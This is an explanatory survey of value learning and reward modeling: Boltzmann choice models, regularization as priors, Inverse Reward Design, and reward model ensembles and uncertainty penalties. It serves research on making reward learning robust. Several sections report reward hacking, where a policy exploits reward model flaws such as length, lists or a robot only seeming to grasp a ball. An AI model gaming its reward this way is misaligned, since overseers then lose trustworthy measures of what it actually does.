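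But the system can't learn how good the other options are. A person who settles on thrillers might think comedies are almost as good or might hate them, and could behave the same way in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the estimated rewards will shrink. This changes if the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and their own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. They will then keep choosing comedies occasionally, and the system can estimate the rewards from how often they choose each kind of film. These theorems are about idealized learners, and the paper leaves several related questions open.

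### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to get people to answer in ways that fit the model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their subjects compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

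Under one model, people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under another, they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that the vehicle's moves are closer to the best possible ones. The models predict different preferences when, for example, the vehicle in one clip picks up a coin while the vehicle in the other heads straight for the destination but doesn't reach it before the clip ends.

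The researchers tried showing people the relevant number for each clip, training them to calculate it, and changing the question. In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" All the subjects learned the true rewards beforehand, so the researchers could check the reward functions inferred from the answers.

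| Change | Model people should follow | People in the changed and control groups | Answers closer to the model? | Better inferred reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the number | Sum of rewards | 39 and 42 | yes | yes |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 and 42 | yes | yes |
| Train | Sum of rewards | 10 and 10 | yes | no, worse |
| Train | Regret | 10 and 10 | yes | yes |
| Train, then test in another game | Sum of rewards | 10 and 10 | yes | yes |
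| Train, then test in another game | Regret | 10 and 10 | no | yes |
| Change the question | Sum of rewards | 9 and 9 | yes, slightly | yes |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | not significantly | yes |

Showing people the number requires knowing the true rewards, so doing so shows only that people can be influenced. Training is more practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted the subjects. In another experiment, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question meant to encourage one model significantly moved people's answers towards a different model.

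The results are encouraging for simple tasks, though most of the groups were very small. Training people to follow the model also can't correct false beliefs about what they are judging. For example, an evaluator who has learned to add up rewards perfectly will still give the robot hand full marks if it only seems to be holding the ball.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose avocado toast is 1 unit better for Alice than cake, and she would agree if she thought about it. But when she sees the cake, temptation adds 2 units to its appeal, so she chooses it 73% of the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and doesn't allow for temptation tries to infer θ, the value of cake minus the value of toast, which is actually −1.

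Starting from a flat prior, the posterior is centred on about 1, and after n choices its standard deviation is roughly

1 / √(n · 0.73 · 0.27)

| Choices observed | Times Alice chose cake | Centre of the posterior for θ | Standard deviation | Probability that toast is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.44 | about 1% |
| 260 | 190 | 1.0 | 0.14 | less than one in a billion |
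| 2,600 | 1,900 | 1.0 | 0.04 | practically zero |

More choices narrow the posterior whether or not the model is right. Testing the model on held-back choices wouldn't reveal an error either, because someone who prefers cake and someone who gives in to it against their own preference would make the same choices here.

A different situation could reveal it. If Alice orders a day in advance, temptation doesn't affect her, and she chooses cake only 27% of the time. An observer who pools 260 choices of each kind will see cake half the time and again make a confident mistake, concluding that θ is 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. But the pooled model predicts cake 50% of the time in both situations, so comparing its predictions with each set of choices separately shows that something is wrong.

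Alice might also say that she wants toast. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses this conflict as its main example. The standard Bayesian method is to multiply the likelihoods from the two sources. Suppose her choices suggest that θ is 1 and her statements suggest that it is −1, each with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying the likelihoods gives an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07. This is more precise than the estimate from either source, although a value of 0 is almost impossible under each source alone. The observer should check whether the sources are compatible before combining them. Here the estimates differ by 2, whereas the difference would typically be about 0.14 if both models were right.

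Sometimes the observer can take a wider posterior as a warning. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that Alice prefers cake by 1 or toast by 1, and at first finds them equally likely. After she chooses cake three times, the probability that she prefers cake is 95%. If she then says that she prefers toast, and the observer assumes that people report their preferences correctly 95% of the time, the probability falls to 51%, so the observer is less certain of what she wants than before she spoke.

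The estimate can widen once by chance even when the model is right. But under a correct model, new data reduce the variance on average, so repeated widening suggests that the model is wrong. This check doesn't work when the observer multiplies normal distributions with fixed errors, or uses an approximation like the one in *The Alignment Auditor*, because the result then only gets narrower, however badly the data conflict.

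After finding a conflict between sources, the observer can look for the faulty assumption or use a broader distribution over possible rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend the broader distribution when it isn't clear which source is wrong. In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice and can choose from flights that cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. If the assistant also considers every trade-off between these two extremes, any of the four flights could be the best, so it should ask her before booking.

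Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for reward functions that explain behaviour between the two extremes. In a small simulated environment, it struck a good balance between keeping options open and giving the machine enough information to act. A variant covers more reward functions, which makes it more likely to include the true one but less informative. Neither method helps much when both sources are wrong in the same way. For example, if Alice also says she wants cake, perhaps because all her friends are ordering it, the sources don't conflict.

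## What each kind of regularization assumes about human values

Suppose a shopper will pay exactly $2 for 100 grams of cheese and two bread rolls. If 100 grams of cheese is worth m1 dollars to the shopper and a roll is worth m2, then

m1 + 2·m2 = 2

In the toy equation, the smallest sum of squares gives the pair (0.4, 0.8), and the smallest sum of absolute values gives (0, 1). Suppose someone offers the shopper either 300 grams of cheese or one roll. Under the first pair, the cheese is worth $1.20 and the roll $0.80, so the shopper should take the cheese. Under the second, the cheese is worth nothing, so the shopper should take the roll. Both pairs fit the purchase perfectly, so the prediction depends entirely on the penalty.

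The solution with the smallest sum of squares also depends on the units. If the observer measures cheese in 10-gram pieces, the coefficient of m1 becomes 10, and the solution values each piece at about $0.19 and a roll at about $0.04, or (1.92, 0.04) in the original units. If the observer measures cheese in kilograms, the solution is about (0.005, 0.998) in the original units, which makes cheese nearly worthless.

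Analysts often avoid this problem by dividing each quantity by its typical variation in the data, but the answer then depends on what the shop sells. If the shop starts offering cheese in more varied sizes, the observer will infer a different taste for cheese.

### Penalties as priors

A penalty on the size of the weights has the same effect as a prior belief about them. Suppose the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and the observer's prior for each weight is a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of τ. The most probable weights are then the ones that minimize

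|F(m) − d|² + (σ²/τ²)·|m|²

This is Tikhonov's formula with α = σ²/τ². In the same way, a penalty on absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior, in which a weight m has probability proportional to exp(−|m|/b) for some scale b.

Choi and Kim show in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several IRL algorithms can be written as maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference. The preference among reward functions becomes the prior, and the measure of fit becomes the likelihood. Maximum-margin planning corresponds to a normal prior, and maximum entropy IRL to a uniform one.

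### Many mild concerns or a few strong ones

A squared penalty is as large for one weight of 10 as for a hundred weights of 1, so it suits people with many mild concerns and hardly any overriding ones. That may be a fair description of someone choosing a flat, who weighs the rent against the light, the noise and a dozen other things, but not of someone who would never eat pork. If the observer has seen this person turn down only a few pork dishes, the penalty spreads the inferred dislike over everything the dishes have in common, such as being fatty and salty.

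A penalty on absolute values, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, suits people who care about only a few things, but care about them a lot. If a normal and a Laplace prior both have a standard deviation of 1, a weight above 4 or below −4 has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 under the normal prior and 1 in 290 under the Laplace. The Laplace prior also makes a negligible weight, within 0.1 of zero, more likely (13% instead of 8%).

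But a Laplace prior gives weights of exactly zero only when the observer reports the peak of the posterior. If b is $1, the peak for the shopper is (0, 1), but the mean is about (0.58, 0.71). An observer using the peak would predict that the shopper will take the roll, while one using the mean would predict the cheese.

AI developers use sparsity to make reward models harder to exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) present a reward model designed to avoid giving high scores for superficial features like length. It scores an answer by adding up a small number of non-negative factors, so a flaw can lower the score only by reducing one or more of these factors. They found that the model reduced reward hacking and handled unfamiliar data better than strong alternatives.

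Sparsity helps here if the superficial features are the ones the model can do without, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose people prefer accurate answers, but accuracy shows up in the data only as ten weak signs, while length predicts the same choices by itself. If each sign needs a weight of 1 and length needs a weight of 5, a penalty on absolute values favours length.

### Values that rarely change, or have few dimensions

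People's goals also change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes an agent that explores a grid, gets thirsty and heads for water, and finally goes home. If the reward function can change at every step, near-Boltzmann behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every state at every step, which comes to 1,250 numbers for 25 squares and 50 steps.

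One way to choose among the solutions is to assume that the reward function changes as rarely as possible. Shehab and colleagues give an algorithm that works backwards from the last step, extending an interval for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this always finds the solution with the fewest changes, because no other solution's intervals can reach further back, and that the running time grows only polynomially with problem size. The proof doesn't show that the agent's goals really changed that rarely.

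In the test, the true reward function changed five times. When the algorithm had only a limited number of recorded trajectories, it searched for the fewest changes compatible with the uncertainty in the data.

| Recorded trajectories | Average number of changes found |
| --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The algorithm never found too many changes, so an observer with little data would think the agent's goals were steadier than they were. Even a million trajectories in a world of 25 squares were too few, and nobody can observe a person living through the same day that many times. The observer also has to decide what counts as a change in values. If the description of each state includes how thirsty the agent is, a single reward function can explain both the exploring and the drinking.

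The other assumption is that the rewards at different times are mixtures of a few underlying patterns. If we put the rewards in a table with one column for each time step, the table's rank is the smallest number of patterns that can produce every column. The lowest-rank solution is hard to find, so Shehab and colleagues minimize the nuclear norm instead, a sum that substitutes for rank much as the sum of absolute values substitutes for the number of non-zero weights. This is an approximation, and they don't prove that it finds the lowest rank.

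It worked well in their test, where the true rewards were mixtures of one pattern for being at home and another for being at the water. They used the recovered rewards to plan in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the optimal behaviour under the true reward, so higher scores are better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
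| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Planned with an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Planned with maximum entropy and a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

With barriers, both older methods did worse than not replanning. But the true rewards had a rank of two, so the low-rank assumption was correct.

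Even a correct rank doesn't reveal what the patterns mean, so someone who learned that human values have ten dimensions still wouldn't know whether fairness is one of them. If the two patterns are "home" and "water", then "home plus water" and "home minus water" explain the same rewards equally well. Shehab and colleagues had to align their patterns with the true ones before comparing them, which would be impossible with a real person.

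### Similar situations and bare outcomes

An observer can also assume that people value similar situations about equally. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, do this with a prior in which the correlation between the rewards of two situations x and x′ is

exp(−½ · Σ Λ_k · (x_k − x′_k)²)

Here x_k is the value of feature k, and Λ_k is how much that feature matters. If two situations differ only in feature k, by 1, and Λ_k is 1, the correlation between their rewards is 0.61. If they differ by 3, it is 0.01. The algorithm learns the Λ values from behaviour, with a penalty that keeps most of them small, so it combines smoothness with sparsity.

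They tested it on a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects. Being near one colour was bad unless another colour was also nearby, which made it good. With 16 or more demonstrations, policies planned with the learned rewards were about as good as those planned with the true rewards. Maximum entropy with a weighted sum of features did worse, even with a Laplace prior, because no weighted sum can represent this pattern accurately. Using a weighted sum was a stronger assumption than the Laplace penalty.

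Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about how warm someone likes their bath, but it fails when a tiny difference matters a great deal. A trace of peanut barely changes a meal, yet it can be dangerous to someone with an allergy. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their basic prior has trouble with sharp boundaries, and they offer a variant that allows rapid changes within part of a feature's range, though the observer still needs a feature that records whether the meal contains peanut.

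Many methods also assume that rewards depend only on the state. Ramachandran and Amir give practical reasons for this: observers usually know little about the value of actions in themselves, and having fewer unknowns reduces the risk of overfitting. Applied to people, however, the assumption is a substantial ethical claim, because it implies that only outcomes matter, not how someone brings them about. Under this assumption, a person who refuses to win by cheating seems to care less about winning. The observer could add "has cheated" to the description of the state, but if states can include everything a person has done, the assumption no longer rules out much.

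### Clear preferences and costly mistakes

Maximum-margin methods assume people have strong reasons for what they do. Suppose someone always buys the blue toothbrush instead of the green one, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The method gives blue a reward of 1 and green −1, the strongest preference the limits allow, even though the shopper may just take whichever toothbrush is closest to the till.

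Maximum entropy assumes instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 1 and two options, people choose the worse option 27% of the time when it gives 1 unit less reward, but only 0.7% of the time when it gives 5 units less.

This is plausible for familiar choices with quick feedback, like which road to take to work. But people have had the least practice at some of their most important decisions. Someone who keeps putting off leaving a bad pension plan makes an expensive mistake that lasts decades, and the model implies that such mistakes are very rare. An observer who relies on the model will probably conclude that the person doesn't care much about retirement.

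### Do values need to be low-dimensional?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only if those values have few dimensions. It suggests that evolution made this possible by steering behaviour through a small number of simple channels in the brain. Inconsistent values would then be a good sign, since compression usually loses information.

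The argument rests on Abbeel and Ng's formula for how many demonstrations are enough for an imitator to come within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ:

2k / (ε·(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10. The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless, while learning simple ones might be feasible.

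The post describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but the largest possible return at this discount rate is 100, so the tolerance is 0.1%. With a tolerance of 10%, the numbers fall to 2.1 million and 12,000. Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations are sufficient, so fewer may be enough.

Measuring errors differently removes most of the gap between the number of demonstrations needed for 10 features and for 1,000. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, keep Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but their algorithm judges the imitator by the feature on which it falls furthest short of the expert. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the imitator's overall shortfall can't be larger than its shortfall on that feature. For a tolerance of 10%, estimating each of the expert's feature totals to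 within 5% of the maximum is then enough. By a standard bound on sampling error, this takes about 1,200 demonstrations for 10 features and 2,100 for 1,000.

Another result suggests that sparsity may matter more than the length of the list of possible concerns. *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* gives a method for learning to answer questions from examples of correct answers. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. Suppose each concern can have one of ten weights. The logarithm is then about 23 for 10 known concerns and about 2,300 for 1,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 matter and the observer doesn't know which, it is about 77.

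All these bounds are about performing as well as the expert, so they don't help the observer choose between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. The post's claim that having few dimensions helps with identifiability is better supported, since Rolland and colleagues' test for two environments is easier to pass with fewer features. But that test requires the observer to know the features already.

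The post also cites evidence from language models. In one study, keeping 4 components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the full effect of training on human preferences. Other researchers found that one or a few directions in a network often control whether it behaves badly in many unrelated ways.

A commenter objects that a single direction for "good" doesn't make goodness simple. A network may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The number is useful only to a network that has already learned the concept of an elephant, which is spread across its weights. Another commenter replies that some of these models fit into 8 gigabytes, along with everything else they store, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than that. This does set an upper limit, but 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits,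 which leaves room for a very complicated concept.

The first commenter seems right to separate the number of dimensions from the complexity of each one. If "good" is already a feature, learning how much someone cares about it only requires learning one weight, and the hard part is getting the feature. Another objection in the discussion is that simple reward signals in the brain can produce complicated values, because people also learn from a lifetime of complicated experience.

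The post proposes testing its claim by asking people to compare pairs of options and measuring how well their answers predict later ones. If values have about 10 dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after about 150 answers. The test would be informative, but its result would depend on the questions. For example, 150 questions about music might reveal 10 dimensions of musical taste without showing what the person would sacrifice for their children. Rare concerns would also have little effect on average accuracy, even if they mattered enormously when they came up.

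### Values that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a different reason for optimism. We can know that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without watching them run away from one. We can infer it from more basic values, such as wanting to stay healthy, and from what people believe about scorpions.

De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

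V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum adds up how much o changes the expected value of each other outcome x. For example, suppose Miriam would give up 10 units of value to avoid the flu. She thinks her risk is 20% without a vaccine and 5% with one. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to her. If she learned that she was immune anyway, it would be worth nothing.

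An ordinary utility function can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it helps prevent the flu. An observer who sees her get vaccinated might therefore conclude that she finds the vaccine rewarding in itself. If a pill that protects people better becomes available, this observer will expect her to keep getting the vaccine, while an observer who understands her reason will expect her to switch.

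This also shows that a sparsity penalty belongs on r rather than V. If Miriam washes her hands, avoids people who cough and opens windows on crowded trains, these count as separate concerns under a penalty on V, but as a single concern about getting ill, combined with some beliefs about how illness spreads, under a penalty on r. Thousands of everyday preferences could come from a few basic ones in this way, so the proposal is compatible with a version of the low-dimensional argument. It doesn't depend on that argument, because the inferences work even if there are many basic values.

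The structure still doesn't resolve the original ambiguity. Miriam may get the vaccine because her employer insists on it, and an observer who sees only the vaccination can't tell whether that is her reason. Moving value from an outcome to the steps that lead to it can also leave behaviour unchanged, as potential shaping does. The observer also has to know what Miriam believes, and her beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is almost harmless.

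### Can a convenient choice be neutral?

People often choose a regularizer because it makes the mathematics easier. Valentine and Sambridge note that geophysicists often use the formula for a normal prior without treating it as a belief, and call the prior's covariance matrix a "regularisation matrix". The choice still affects the answer, even when it isn't meant as a belief.

Translating a penalty into a prior can reveal a strange belief. For the two nearly identical measurements with the solution (1, 1), α = 0.01 was a good choice when the errors were about 0.005. This corresponds to a prior with τ = 0.05, under which a value of 1 is twenty standard deviations from zero. No analyst who got (1, 1) would defend that belief. The penalty is still useful, but only because it stabilizes the calculation.

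A uniform prior isn't neutral either. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, whose true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves the agent right 60% of the time and left 40% of the time, and the other always returns it to the left end. The best policy is to head right in every state, and the observer sees the agent do this. The observer also knows that the middle three rewards are zero and that the other two are between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior on those two rewards, the posterior mean makes it optimal to return to the left end from the first two states, which contradicts the observed behaviour.

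The same error occurs in the first state even with normal priors centred on the true rewards. Choi and Kim conclude that observers should report the most probable reward function instead of the mean. But limiting the rewards to between 0 and 1 also contributes to the error. Cutting the two normal priors off at those limits changes their means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the two ends look almost equally good before the observer has any data.

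A poor prior can also go unnoticed when researchers check only how well the resulting policy performs. In a test on larger grids with 36 unknown weights, Choi and Kim compared a uniform prior with the normal distribution from which they had drawn the true weights. The uniform prior gave a much worse account of what the agent valued, with an error of 4.45 in the inferred weights, compared with 0.83 for the normal prior. Yet the resulting policies fell short of the best possible return by about the same amount, 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the normal one.

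The best defence of a regularizer chosen for convenience is that the conclusion still holds when the observer reruns the analysis with another penalty and other reasonable units. In the shopper's case, every version gives $4 as the value of 200 grams of cheese and four rolls, but the versions differ on whether the shopper would choose 300 grams of cheese over one roll.

### What a family of answers still assumes

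The choice of penalty matters less if the observer keeps a whole family of answers. Suppose the values of 100 grams of cheese and of a roll have independent priors centred on zero. The probability that the shopper would rather have 300 grams of cheese than a roll is 55% under normal priors with a standard deviation of $1, and 57% under Laplace priors with b = $1. The two penalties gave opposite predictions, but the corresponding distributions both give probabilities close to 50%.

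The units still matter. The table shows what happens if the observer always uses a standard deviation of $1 for the value of one unit of cheese, whatever the unit is. The last column leaves out probabilities and assumes only that neither food has a negative value.

| Unit of cheese | Choice predicted by the smallest sum of squares | Chance that the cheese is better | Possible value of the cheese minus the roll |
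| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 grams | cheese | 80% | −$1 to $6 |
| 100 grams | cheese | 55% | −$1 to $6 |
| 1 kilogram | roll | 0.2% | −$1 to $6 |

When an observer reports a distribution, the assumption is in the prior instead. Nobody would believe all three of these priors, because they contradict each other about the value of cheese, but an observer who sets every standard deviation to 1 by default could end up with any of them.

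The set does better here because its only assumption, that the two values aren't negative, doesn't depend on the unit. Limiting their sum of squares would bring the problem back. However, the set is too wide to predict the shopper's choice.

All the rows also assume that 300 grams of cheese is worth three times as much as 100 grams. But the shopper may want cheese only as a filling for the rolls, which would make cheese worthless without them. No reward function in any of these families can express this, because the observer gave each food a fixed value per unit. Valentine and Sambridge similarly warn geophysicists who draw candidate models from a prior that the results are meaningless if the real Earth isn't among the possibilities. The observer would have to think of adding a feature for cheese and rolls together before any regularizer or prior could give it a weight.

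## Whether acting on many candidates is safer than acting on one

Someone who keeps several candidate reward functions still needs a rule for choosing what to do when the functions rank the options differently. For example, five reward models might score three possible answers to a user's question and not all give the same answer the highest score.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
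| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flashy | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Unusual | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

If only the plain and flashy answers are available, maximizing the average selects the flashy one because of a single high score, which may be an error. Maximizing the worst case or subtracting a penalty for disagreement selects the plain one. However, four of the five models score the unusual answer more than three times as high as the plain one, and the worst-case rule still prefers the plain answer, while the penalty rule prefers the unusual one.

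The penalty rule depends on the units, though. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the averages by 10 and the variances by 100, so the unusual answer now gets −365 and the plain one 30. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem.

Another option is to ask a person whenever the candidates disagree about which answer is best.

### A stated reward as evidence

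Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat a stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function for the grass and dirt she expects the robot to encounter. The robot then comes across lava, which the reward function doesn't mention, and drives into it.

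They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the list of true weights, the probability that the designer states a particular reward function is proportional to

exp(β · w·φ)

Here φ lists the feature totals the robot would collect in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If there is no lava in training, the total for lava is zero, so the true weight on lava has no effect on this probability. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward function and keeps its prior beliefs about it.

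Suppose the prior makes every lava weight from −10 to 10 equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes the average reward will take a shortcut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among weights sampled from the posterior. Here the worst case is −10 for each square of lava, so the robot goes around.

A planner can take the worst case for the whole path or separately for each step. Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ice. One candidate gives them −10 and 8, and another gives them 8 and −10. The path scores −2 under either candidate, but taking the worst case at each step gives −20. The stepwise rule is more cautious, and it was much more reliable in their tests. They think this is because they could sample only a limited number of candidates. The stepwise rule needs one sample that scores lava low and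 another that scores ice low, while the whole-path rule needs a single sample that scores both low.

The worst case also depends on where each candidate's zero is. Suppose action A is worth 5 and B is worth 1 under one candidate, while A is worth 4 and B is worth 5 under another. The worst cases are 4 for A and 1 for B, so the robot chooses A. If we measure values relative to B, B is worth 0 under both candidates and A is worth 4 or −1, so the robot chooses B, even though the difference between A and B under each candidate is the same as before. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each action with the best one under the same candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead tried several reference points, and got the best results by giving the average features of the training environment a value of zero. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

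In the main tests, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both robots did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to use a weighted sum of the original numbers to explain behaviour planned on these classifications, and also work out how uncertain the weights were.

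The method also handled a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, so the robot couldn't tell which of them Alice's reward was about. In the test, some squares registered as the target on only one sensor. The cautious robot went to the target that registered on both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this robot avoids good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants.

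### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can apply the same rules to an ensemble of reward models, in the hope that an answer which exploits a flaw in one won't score well on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human judges disagree at least that often.

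In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest combined score. According to the large reward model, the answers chosen by ensembles were up to about 30% better than those chosen by single models, and up to about 75% better when some labels were flipped. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores also prevented overoptimization, where pushing the learned score higher starts to lower the true one. Averaging the scores didn't prevent it when some labels were flipped.

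When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to stop overoptimization, and performance suffered.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each language model. The reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on comparisons held back from training. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

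Comparisons of answers to the same question determine each reward model's scores only up to an added constant, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to bring the scores to a common level before combining them. If one model's scores are all 10 points too high, it will rarely give the lowest score, so it will have little effect under the worst-case rule. They fixed this with a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

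They compared single reward models with ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they chose the highest-scoring of several summaries and checked whether a larger reward model preferred it to a summary from the original language model.

| Source of the score | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
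| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |

The choice of rule for combining scores made little difference. Taking the average was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was worst overall.

Even the more varied ensembles shared flaws. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores didn't help. Similarly, in the table at the start of this section, an answer that all five models scored 12 would win under every rule.

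Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a good sign of uncertainty for answers close to the boundary between good and bad, but can be too low for answers far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a language model towards those answers, on which all the reward models may make the same mistake.

The labels may account for some of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random errors don't consistently favour any one feature. In the other study, human judges slightly preferred longer summaries, so every reward model trained on their judgements could learn to reward length.

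Training several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as a single network with several output layers. But the members of such an ensemble share their pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this makes them less varied. Duan and colleagues think ensembles treat only the symptoms of reward hacking. Their own reward model is a single network that adds up a few non-negative factors, with probability distributions on both the factors in an answer and the weight of each factor.

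### Penalizing uncertain rewards

More recent methods try to measure uncertainty better and then avoid it. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) start from how often people have compared each course of events with others. One that won 3 of 4 comparisons has the same win rate as one that won 300 of 400, but we know much less about it. If we initially treat every chance of winning as equally likely, the standard deviation is about 18 percentage points after the 4 comparisons and 2 points after the 400. The researchers train a network to estimate such distributions, use them to learn a distribution over rewards, and choose the policy with the highest average reward across its worst outcomes.

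They tested the method in simulated maze and robot tasks with risky areas, where random noise disturbed the agent's movements. The table compares the method with a standard one that uses a single reward function and with a cautious policy based on an ensemble of five.

| Task | Method | Average reward | Average reward in the worst 10% of episodes | Steps in the risky area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
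| Second maze | One reward function | 63.2 | 42.3 | 121 |
| Second maze | Cautious ensemble | 65.8 | 48.3 | 98 |
| Second maze | Xu and colleagues | 65.4 | 53.1 | 5 |
| Four-legged robot | One reward function | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot | Cautious ensemble | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot | Xu and colleagues | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

The new method did best in the worst cases, but its average reward for the robot was lower than either alternative's. Uncertainty was a good guide to danger in this test because the noise made paths through the risky areas more varied, so each one appeared in fewer comparisons. But in other settings, a rare path might be unusually good.

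Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on human judgements of helpfulness and safety. They report that their method reduced harmful answers to 280 test prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. They argue that harmful text is rare in the training data and therefore uncertain. Good answers to unusual questions are rare too, so the same penalty could discourage them.

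In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) gives less weight to rewards when there is high disagreement either within an ensemble of networks that estimate each action's value or between the people who rate the action. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds compared with nine other reinforcement learning methods. It also kept safety violations close to zero when Singha added 10–30% noise to the ratings. The raters were simulated, and the tests didn't include language models.

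Singha assumes that the expected error in the reward is at most an increasing function of these two disagreements. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate this assumption, because the reward models agreed on them. Human raters can also agree on a mistake, for instance if they all prefer confident answers.

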